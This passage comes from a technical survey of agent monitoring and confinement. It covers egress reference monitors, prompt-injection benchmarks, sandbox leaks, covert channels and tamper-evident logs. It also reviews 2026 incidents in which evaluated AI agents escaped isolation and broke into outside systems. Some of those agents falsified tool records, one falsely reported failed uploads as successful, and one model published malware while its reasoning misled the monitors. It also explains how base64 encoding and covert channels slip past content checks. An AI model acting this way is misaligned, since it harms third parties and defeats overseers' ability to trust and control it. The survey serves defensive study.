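2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as its destination or the command it runs, come from a trusted source?
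3. May the destination receive the data that the effect carries?

If the answers to the second and third questions are both yes, Kairos releases the effect. Otherwise it defers. For example, it releases a request that carries public data to an address in the user's task, but sends the same request to the oracle if the address came from an e-mail.

Kairos can't follow a value through the model, so it compares text. It keeps a set of values from trusted sources and accepts a steering value only if it equals one of them, ignoring spaces and capitalisation. For secrets, it searches the outgoing content for any short piece of text that came from a sensitive source. Kairos defers a trusted value it doesn't recognise but may release an unrecognised secret. The authorization claim therefore assumes that the agent may obey planted instructions but does not deliberately disguise values.

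Suppose that in the report example both files are in the working directory, the policy marks keys.env as sensitive, and the task names the approved host. Kairos would release version A's upload and defer B's, which contains the keys. It would correctly release C's, unless a common word or number in keys.env happened to appear in the summary. It would wrongly release D's, because the transformed key matches nothing. Tether blocks both C and D.

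Strictly conservative labels would catch D, but Kairos's designers expect that they would defer nearly all effects after the first untrusted read.

The oracle can be a person, another policy engine or a language model. In the experiments, it was a separate model that had no tools and received the task, the policy, the trace, the held effects and the untrusted text behind them. An attacker may be able to persuade the oracle through that text. But the oracle can release only what the policy deferred, and an unreadable answer counts as a refusal. How much this limits the damage depends on how many explicit prohibitions the operator has written.

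### Benchmarks without a machine boundary

The researchers tested Kairos on AgentDojo and two related benchmarks, AgentDyn and AutoDojo. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers the next steps as it works. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get it past the defence.

| Benchmark | Agent | Attacks that succeed, without and with Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with Kairos |
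|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4%, 8.8% | 66.7%, 65.3% |

Each configuration ran once, and AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, so the rise in completion from 82.7% to 85.1% is too small to count as an improvement. On the other two benchmarks, the figures without Kairos come from the benchmarks' own publications, so differences in setup may account for part of the gap.

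In the same AgentDojo test, Progent let 11.5% of attacks succeed and completed 78.2% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL let 0.2% of attacks succeed but completed only 38.0% of the tasks. Kairos's main advantage is that it keeps the agent useful for ordinary tasks.

A strict version of Kairos, which refuses everything that the policy would defer, had about the same attack success rate but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The policy alone had stopped the attacks, and deferral and the oracle let the full version complete more ordinary tasks. In runs without attacks, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the oracle refused only one of the effects that reached it.

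Holding effects reduced utility more on AgentDyn. A stand-in reply is of little use when the next step needs the real one. During attacks, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

Most ordinary injections introduce a new recipient or address, which fails the policy's test for trusted values. The attacks that survived on AutoDojo used tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The oracle treated the attacker's instructions in that document as authorised by the user. AutoDojo's attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, so an attacker who knows the policy and the oracle might succeed more than 8.8% of the time.

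The benchmarks in these tests simulate their tools as objects in memory, so no file operation or network request crosses a machine boundary. The researchers wrote an adapter that turned each simulated call into an outgoing event and each result into an incoming one. They also declared which tools were reversible and which argument held the destination. At the edge of a real machine, Kairos would have only a path or host and some content. *Kairos* acknowledges that a policy at the edge can express only some of the rules that a policy about tools can, and that the rest would have to go to the oracle. The 83% figure may therefore be too optimistic for a real deployment.

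The results are good evidence that the decision procedure works when it receives named tool calls. Every action in the benchmarks was a tool call, so they provide little evidence about opaque scripts, which are the main reason to put a monitor at the edge. The case for confinement is based on the design rather than on the benchmarks. The researchers also measured speed on the real channels, where monitoring added about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a web request.

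### When a second control reopens a path

A sandbox with no network access stops a secret from leaving, but it also stops a legitimate report, so an operator may add a mediator, a program on the host that sends approved requests on the agent's behalf. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested this combination with an agent that ran on a small local model and worked on repository tasks. In the attack runs, a file or tool result contained an instruction to do something harmful, such as sending the secrets file to the service that normally receives the agent's status reports.

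Two local servers recorded everything they received, and each run had its own secret marker, so the researchers could measure leaks without relying on the defences' logs. They counted a run as harmful if the marker reached either server, if the forbidden server received anything, or if a protected file changed. The guard in the table checks tool calls before they run. Its rule for uploads covers the destination but not the content.

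| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Ordinary tasks completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, larger study | Ordinary tasks completed, larger study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0: no defence | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| B1: guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| B2: strict sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| B3: guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
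| B4: the same with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The pilot had 110 runs and the larger study 300. In both, the strict sandbox prevented all observed harm but also caused every ordinary task that needed an upload to fail. The mediator restored those uploads, but it also delivered secrets, because the guard had approved the destination and the sandbox no longer blocked the transfer. In the pilot, the two harmful runs under B3 were the same kind of leak that the guard alone had missed, so adding the sandbox and mediator had not helped with it. In the larger study, the combination did better than the guard alone because the sandbox still protected files.

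B4's content check refuses any upload that contains a complete line of the secrets file. In the larger study, the agent twice sent the secret's value without the name that precedes it in the file, so no complete line matched. Kairos's proxy, also a mediator with a content check, compares smaller pieces of text and might have caught these leaks, but it would miss an encoded secret.

Encoded secrets also caused an initial undercount of leaks. In a further 72 runs, Singh and Srinivasa included an attack that asked for the secrets file in base64, a standard way to write data as plain characters. B4 let it through both times. The researchers' detector found five encoded disclosures across all configurations, but they found three more when they decoded the received messages separately. The detector had missed these because it searched only for certain forms, and the same secret can look different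 in base64 depending on the text around it. Two of the missed leaks were in runs with the guard alone, which raised the number of harmful runs in that configuration from two to four out of six.

Another configuration blocked all uploads and shell commands after the agent had read the secrets file. This is essentially Schneider's rule against sending after reading. It prevented the observed leaks, but the agent sometimes had a legitimate reason to read the file. After such a read, the rule blocked every harmless upload the agent tried, as well as commands that only encoded a public file.

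The researchers next tried permitting only four exact messages. This stopped both attacks but also both legitimate uploads, whose only error was that the agent had written a line break as a backslash and the letter "n". A revised rule that accepted either form let both legitimate uploads through and still stopped both attacks. The agent had claimed that its upload succeeded after each of the four earlier refusals, so its account would have been a poor substitute for the servers' records.

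These studies were small, with one model, two repeats of each test and attacks that did not adapt. Both failed uploads in the pilot were repeats of a single task. The sandbox had no harm in 14 runs, but the 95% upper limit on its rate of harm is still about 19%. The studies show that approving a destination does not amount to approving the content, but they can't show how often a real deployment would leak. The guard received the content of each upload but had no rule about it, so the failure isn't inherent to guards.

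### Computation inside the machine

Monitoring at the edge doesn't record what happens between an input and an output, so Kairos cannot confirm that report.py checked the sales totals. A collector of tool calls cannot confirm this either, and Tracekit Box has the same limitation.

Kairos's events also don't identify processes, so if two agents share one microVM, the events don't show which of them sent a request. A collector of system calls inside the machine could show this, but an agent that took over the machine's kernel could falsify the collector's record. The operator therefore couldn't rely on that record as much as on the one made at the edge.

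Data can also lose its label inside the machine. *Kairos* notes that if the policy marks a file path as sensitive and the agent moves the data elsewhere before reading it, the mark does not persist. The monitor at the edge may record the move and the read correctly but no longer identify the data as sensitive.

### Covert channels

Kairos provides a weaker guarantee than what Lampson (1973) called "confinement" in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Lampson wanted to run an untrusted program on private data and ensure that it could pass information only to its caller. Kairos ensures that every effect passes through the monitor, but an approved effect can still carry hidden information.

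Lampson distinguished storage that another program can read, legitimate channels such as the bill for a service, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can use a covert channel by varying how heavily it uses the computer while another program measures the slowdown. Noise slows such a channel, but a suitable code can still get the message through.

Lampson's remedy was to let the caller determine everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels, and to have the operating system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. Since that could be inefficient, he suggested limiting the channels' capacity as a more efficient alternative. Both approaches require finding the channels first, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

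*AgenticOS* (2026), which proposes an operating system design for agents, lists several covert channels that remain even when agents can send only structured messages. An agent can encode information in the time between calls, the length of its output, its choice among acceptable wordings, or whether it makes a call at all. The design uses fixed time windows, padded messages and templates to reduce these channels, but the paper does not claim that these measures eliminate them.

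Even a dull report can have a surprising amount of capacity. Suppose that the sales summary lists ten regions and may list them in any order. The number of possible orders, and the information that one choice can carry, are:

```
10! = 3,628,800
log2(3,628,800) ≈ 21.8 bits
```

At that rate, six uploads could carry a 128-bit key, even though every figure is correct and a reader would find nothing odd. Requiring a fixed order removes this channel.

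*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) applies Lampson's less demanding alternative, limiting how much a covert channel can leak, to an agent's messages. The monitor puts text into a standard form, removes invisible characters and can have a language model rephrase the message. It also keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination. The more hidden data a message could contain, the more of the budget it uses. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

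Metere tested this with 15 working methods of hiding data in text, images and sound. The measured capacity fell to zero for every channel that the monitor could destroy without ruining the content. The average brightness of images could still carry a small amount of data. Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, built both the defence and the tests, and the results don't show that the defence stops methods that weren't tested. The agent can also always convey at least one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

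A channel may be too slow to leak a large customer database but fast enough to leak a password or a key. Operators who cap the rate therefore also need to consider how long the agent runs and the size of the secret.

### What a remote service does with a request

After a permitted request leaves the machine, the monitor can record only the reply. The approved host in the report example might store the summary privately, publish it or e-mail it to a thousand people, and the request could be identical in all three cases.

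*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), which is about controlling agents whose tools and behaviour change over time, gives a condition that covers this problem:

```
Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)
```

Req(a) is the set of effects that the monitor verified when it checked action *a*, and Eff(S, a) is the set that the action produces in state *S*. The monitor's approval is sound only if every effect in Eff(S, a) is also in Req(a). The operator can make a good case that this holds for a file write on the host, but for a remote service it depends on someone else's software, which may change without notice.

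Some permitted services can forward requests to other hosts. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), a reconstruction of how a large group of agents coordinated through a wiki, reports that the agents reached outside addresses almost entirely through permitted services that fetch pages on request. A list of approved hosts limits only which services an agent can contact directly. To limit what those services fetch, a policy would also have to cover the addresses inside the requests.

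Deferral can't help once a request has left the machine. Kairos can discard a staged file, but it can't recall a message from a server, and it would not detect harm the service causes afterwards unless a reply contained some sign of it.

Lampson also required that if a confined program calls another program that the user doesn't trust, the called program must be confined as well. An operator can follow this rule for a script on the same machine by keeping it inside the machine's edge. The operator can't confine somebody else's server, so they have to trust the service, send it only data that is safe to disclose, or block the request.

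## Gaps, tampering and reconstruction after the event

Once a request has left the machine, an operator has to reconstruct what happened from stored records. These can mislead because someone changed them after the collector wrote them, or because the collector never recorded the event. Cryptography protects well against later changes but does little about events the collector missed.

### A chain over three records

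A hash chain ties each record to all the records before it. It uses a cryptographic hash function H, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Suppose that a collector records three events while version B of report.py, the version that leaks the keys, is running:

```
r1 = report.py starts                  h1 = H(r1)
r2 = it connects to the approved host  h2 = H(h1, r2)
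r3 = report.py ends                    h3 = H(h2, r3)
```

The collector then sends h3 to an auditor on another machine. Later, the auditor can recompute the chain from the stored records and compare the result with h3:

- If someone has changed the host in r2, then h2 comes out different, and so does h3.
- If someone has deleted r2, the chain goes from h1 straight to r3 and also ends in a different value.
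- If someone has deleted r3, the remaining records form a valid chain, but it ends in h2.
- If the script opened keys.env after r1 and the collector did not record it, the stored records still give h3, and the auditor finds nothing wrong.

Version A would produce the same three records and the same h3, so neither the records nor the chain distinguishes the versions.

The auditor's copy of h3 is essential because someone who can rewrite the log can also recompute every hash after the change. Digital signatures make this harder. The collector signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder can't sign a rewritten chain without the private key, but someone who has the key can give a false record a valid signature.

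Sequence numbers can reveal missing events, but only if the system numbers the events before it loses any. If the kernel numbers events and then drops one because a buffer is full, the reader finds number 17 followed by number 19. If the collector numbers only the events that come out of the buffer, the numbers stay consecutive and the reader cannot detect the loss from them.

An outside witness protects against a dishonest owner of the log. The witness signs a checkpoint, which contains the log's length and latest hash, and refuses to sign a later checkpoint that doesn't extend the earlier one. The owner can still rewrite records added since the last checkpoint, but rewriting older ones would contradict a checkpoint the witness has signed.

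In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach studied logs kept by an untrusted owner. Auditors ask the owner to prove that a given record is still in the log and that today's log extends yesterday's. In a plain hash chain, checking an old record means recomputing every later hash. Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree, so the size of a proof grows with the logarithm of the log's length. For a million records, a proof needs about 20 hashes.

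### A signed record of an isolated agent

*Tracekit Box* applies these methods to agents. Each run has its own hash chain inside a larger hash tree, and outside witnesses can sign the tree's checkpoints. A signer that the agent can't reach creates the records.

The agent's virtual machine has no network card, so everything that leaves it must pass through a few exits on the host. The signer decides in advance whether to allow a command started from the host, an outgoing connection or a change to the user's project files. The record of each decision normally includes the outcome. Other entries are observations, for example that the agent used a secret or called a model. The real secret stays on the host, which inserts it into requests to approved destinations and records the secret's name and the destination. This observation is labelled "untrusted" because it depends on the agent's input.

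The system's rules for lost records are stricter than usual. *Tracekit Box* argues that a silent loss is worse than a record nobody promised, because a reader can't distinguish "did not happen" from "was not recorded". The system therefore responds to failures as follows:

- If the signer stops answering, no further command or connection can start.
- If an essential observation doesn't fit in the queue, which holds 4,096, the system stops the agent's machine and writes a gap record that counts the loss.
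- If the signer doesn't accept the outcome of a command, a gap record counts it, but the machine keeps running.
- If the system itself refuses more than 20 connections in a second, it records the rest only as a total.

An agent could presumably stop its own run by flooding the queue. That is an acceptable risk if the operator needs the evidence more than the finished work.

The published demonstration has 102 signed records, 46 of them decisions. The verification tool confirmed that every signature was valid, that the run's chain was in order, and that its first and last records were in the tree. But a person typed the commands, no outside witness signed the checkpoint, and the signer ran under the same user account as the rest of the system. Another program under that account could have forged records, although the agent could not.

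The tool's report also lists processes as "not covered". A script that the agent starts inside the machine can run a hundred commands and leave no record except where they use an exit. In the report example, the record would contain a connection to the approved host and, if the operator started report.py from the host, the command that runs it. By default, the system doesn't decrypt traffic to hosts with no assigned secret, so all four versions could leave the same entries.

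Even the claim that every connection is in the record holds only if the machine has no other way out. The signed file includes a claim that the run took place in such a machine, but it can't prove this. All 13 scripted tests of the exits passed, but the developer wrote them, and nobody has yet reported a test in which a capable agent tried to escape.

### How events go missing

A collector that runs in the agent's own process loses any data still in memory if the process crashes. Code that the agent runs in that process may also be able to alter or stop the collector. For this reason, *Tracekit Box* records from outside the virtual machine, even though this means it records less.

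Heavy load causes another kind of loss. A collector in the kernel typically puts records into a fixed-size buffer, which ordinary software empties. Suppose a script causes 80,000 events per second, the software can process 50,000, and the buffer holds 10,000. The buffer fills in a third of a second, and the collector then loses 30,000 events per second, or 37.5%. The loss happens at the busiest moments, such as when a script is copying thousands of files, so it could look negligible when averaged over a day. A hostile program could also create the load on purpose. The alternative is to pause the program until the buffer has room, which keeps the record complete but slows the work.

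Timeouts and retries can make a trace differ from what the other side received. Many network libraries repeat a failed request without notifying the program that made it. If report.py sends its summary and gets no answer in time, the library may send it twice more. The trace then has one call and one result, while the host may have three copies. An identifier that stays the same across attempts would let the operator match the trace to the host's log, if the host keeps one and its owner will share it.

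Some gaps are deliberate because complete logs are expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. They argue that records of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost too much to store and process, and that the data is spread among companies that don't share it. They suggest recording less detail overall and monitoring high-stakes work more closely, and point to network security, where operators may log one packet in 1,000.

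For a search after an incident, that sampling rate is very low. If the collector chooses packets at random and a leak takes *k* packets, the chance that the log contains at least one of them is:

```
1 − 0.999^k
```

If a monitor randomly samples one packet in 1,000, its chance of capturing at least one packet of a transfer is 0.1% for a transfer of one packet, 9.5% for 100 packets and 63% for 1,000. Sampling gives good estimates of total traffic, but it would probably miss a short upload that contains a key.

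A monitoring system can also reduce overhead by doing less analysis instead of keeping fewer records. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. A system like this can still store everything, so investigators can later search for things the light check wasn't designed to find.

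An operator that deletes logs after a fixed period loses the evidence of any incident that takes longer than that to discover. Some incidents in 2026 took months to discover.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had set up a message board on a shared server.

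OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI supplied their two main sources. One was a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and reasoning.

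OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI added a broader one, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. METR could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could also redact the published report, though the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

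The investigators established from these records that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The investigators could also trace many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so reconstruct how joint projects developed.

With two sources, the investigators could estimate how much was missing. They randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked in their transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's work, partly because its environment had restarted, and an unknown share ended early. With a sample of 100, an estimate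 of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

The same method can't measure communication that left no entry on the board, and agents also exchanged data elsewhere, including on outside services. Scans of the transcripts suggest that this was a small minority of the communication, but an agent that never used the board and whose transcript was missing would appear in neither source.

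The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover these within the available time and computing budget. METR reconstructed approximate times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI did retrieve. The reconstructed times are accurate enough to chart activity by the hour, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first when they acted moments apart.

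The investigators couldn't read all this material themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models under investigation. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its conduct seem more innocent. METR found no case of deliberate deception by its analysis agents but could not rule it out.

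### False entries and possible deletions

Agents in the incident tried to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read them. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contain false tool calls, in which the recorded command differs from the one that ran. The examples it found were small experiments and easy to recognise. It found no subtle or large-scale falsification, but fully successful falsification might leave no trace. The investigators doubt that this happened because they would also expect to see partial successes, and saw none.

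In its own technical report, published the same day, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI was describing a different set of attempts, but OpenAI doesn't specify either in that passage. At a minimum, an outside reader can't assume that every tool call shown in these transcripts matches the command that ran.

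A hash chain would not have helped, because these entries were already false when the collector recorded them. To detect the substituted command, the operator would need another record from somewhere the agent couldn't control, such as a process list made outside the agent's machine.

Agents may also have been able to edit or delete messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because by July 19 they had gained administrator rights on computers that ran the board's server. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the board in any important way, partly because it saw no attempt succeed. However, it had no transcripts from the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. If the board had used a hash chain and an outside witness had signed a checkpoint of it on July 13, investigators could have checked whether anyone changed the earlier messages after that date.

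Claims that something did not happen also depend on the logs. For example, OpenAI reports finding no evidence that any of its systems ran a piece of altered software that agents had planted. That finding is reassuring only to the extent that the logs would have recorded such a run and have survived intact.

### Nine days, and several earlier warnings

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on July 20, nine days after it began. By then, OpenAI's tools had raised several alerts:

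| Date | What the alert concerned | What OpenAI concluded |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Scanning inside the research network | The evaluation's agents were responsible, but it didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | A failure of the shared server | Agents had gained administrator control, so staff took the server offline |
| July 19 | Unusual requests linked to the server's accounts | The evaluation was behaving unexpectedly, with no known link to Hugging Face |

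An internal team had also observed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission around May 26. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident response leaders did not recognise the importance of the agents' communication in early July. The company resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7, one day before the events that led to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

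OpenAI took 23 days after the June alert to make the connection, mainly because responders had not concluded that agents behaving this way could attack another company. They had already identified the evaluation and the message board, so missing records had little to do with the delay.

### What Hugging Face's records added

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

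The two companies connected OpenAI's agents to the attack by comparing evidence. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

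Each side had information that the other lacked. OpenAI's transcripts contained the agents' commands, messages and reasoning, while Hugging Face's logs recorded what reached its servers. The shared credentials, server name and account made it possible to link the two sets of records. Linking them would probably have taken longer if the agents had used different credentials and a different account in each attack.

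The affected party's evidence can also be used to check the operator's account, since the agents' transcripts may be incomplete or false. The investigators from METR and Redwood relied mainly on data from OpenAI. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of what the models did in both companies' networks.

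### Transcripts that nobody had searched

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own records on July 23, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before the review found them.

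Unlike Hugging Face, the affected organisations had not raised the alarm. Anthropic notified all three on July 27, and the two it could reach had not detected the activity. The discoveries therefore came only from the transcripts. An operator can't assume from a lack of complaints that its agents have done no harm.

The first search was also incomplete. It relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set from runs that turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while preparing transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, about seven months earlier. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 90 days, the record of that incident would already have been gone.

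In a follow-up assessment published in September, Anthropic describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging but is only weak evidence of the search's accuracy. If the four were a random sample of such incidents, the 95% upper limit on the search's miss rate would still be about 53%.

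On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases that the company considers significantly less severe. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data access, and evaded limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal effects outside the company and that it has notified each agency.

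According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese news report, these findings came from the same review that began in July. Anthropic first concentrated on hacking tests without internet access, then extended the review to tests that use real websites, employees' use of Claude, and training environments with internet access. The public account appeared about eleven weeks after the review began, and the actions took place before or during the review.

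For most of these cases, outsiders have only Anthropic's description. Anthropic doesn't name the organisations and gives less detail than usual, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names and details, readers can't compare Anthropic's account with the organisations' own logs.

For example, a Claude model sent an invented witness account through a police form for tips about an unsolved murder. ITmedia reports that the tip was classified as spam and never reached the investigators, and that Anthropic informed the Philadelphia police on October 8. A transcript could show that the model submitted the form, but not what happened to the tip afterwards.

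### Conduct and stated reasons

Many of these transcripts include the model's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it acts. Investigators can't assume that this text gives the real cause of what the model did.

In July, Anthropic said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. In September, it withdrew the strong version of this claim, saying that it should not have based the claim solely on what Claude said it believed. It remained undisputed that a model called Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package and that 15 real systems had installed it.

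To test Mythos 5's stated reason for acting, that it thought the environment was simulated, researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, given single tool results without the earlier context, were also much more likely to judge that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

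The same technique can show whether a single run was typical. An internal research model had stopped its attack after it realised that the target was real, which Anthropic had counted as an encouraging sign. When the researchers restarted it, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so the original transcript, though accurate, was a poor guide to how the model usually behaves.

A model's reasoning can mislead an automated monitor as well. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's text led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was taking place. They caught the other incidents in the test.

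In the Hugging Face case, investigators agree on much of what the agents did but not entirely on why. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI's technical report likewise describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. They could already produce the required answers, but believed the scorer would reject an answer they had not obtained in the intended way.

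Reruns like those at Anthropic might help to settle this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. METR also asks for complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. It could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that the investigators had to infer the agents' motives from transcripts and messages alone.
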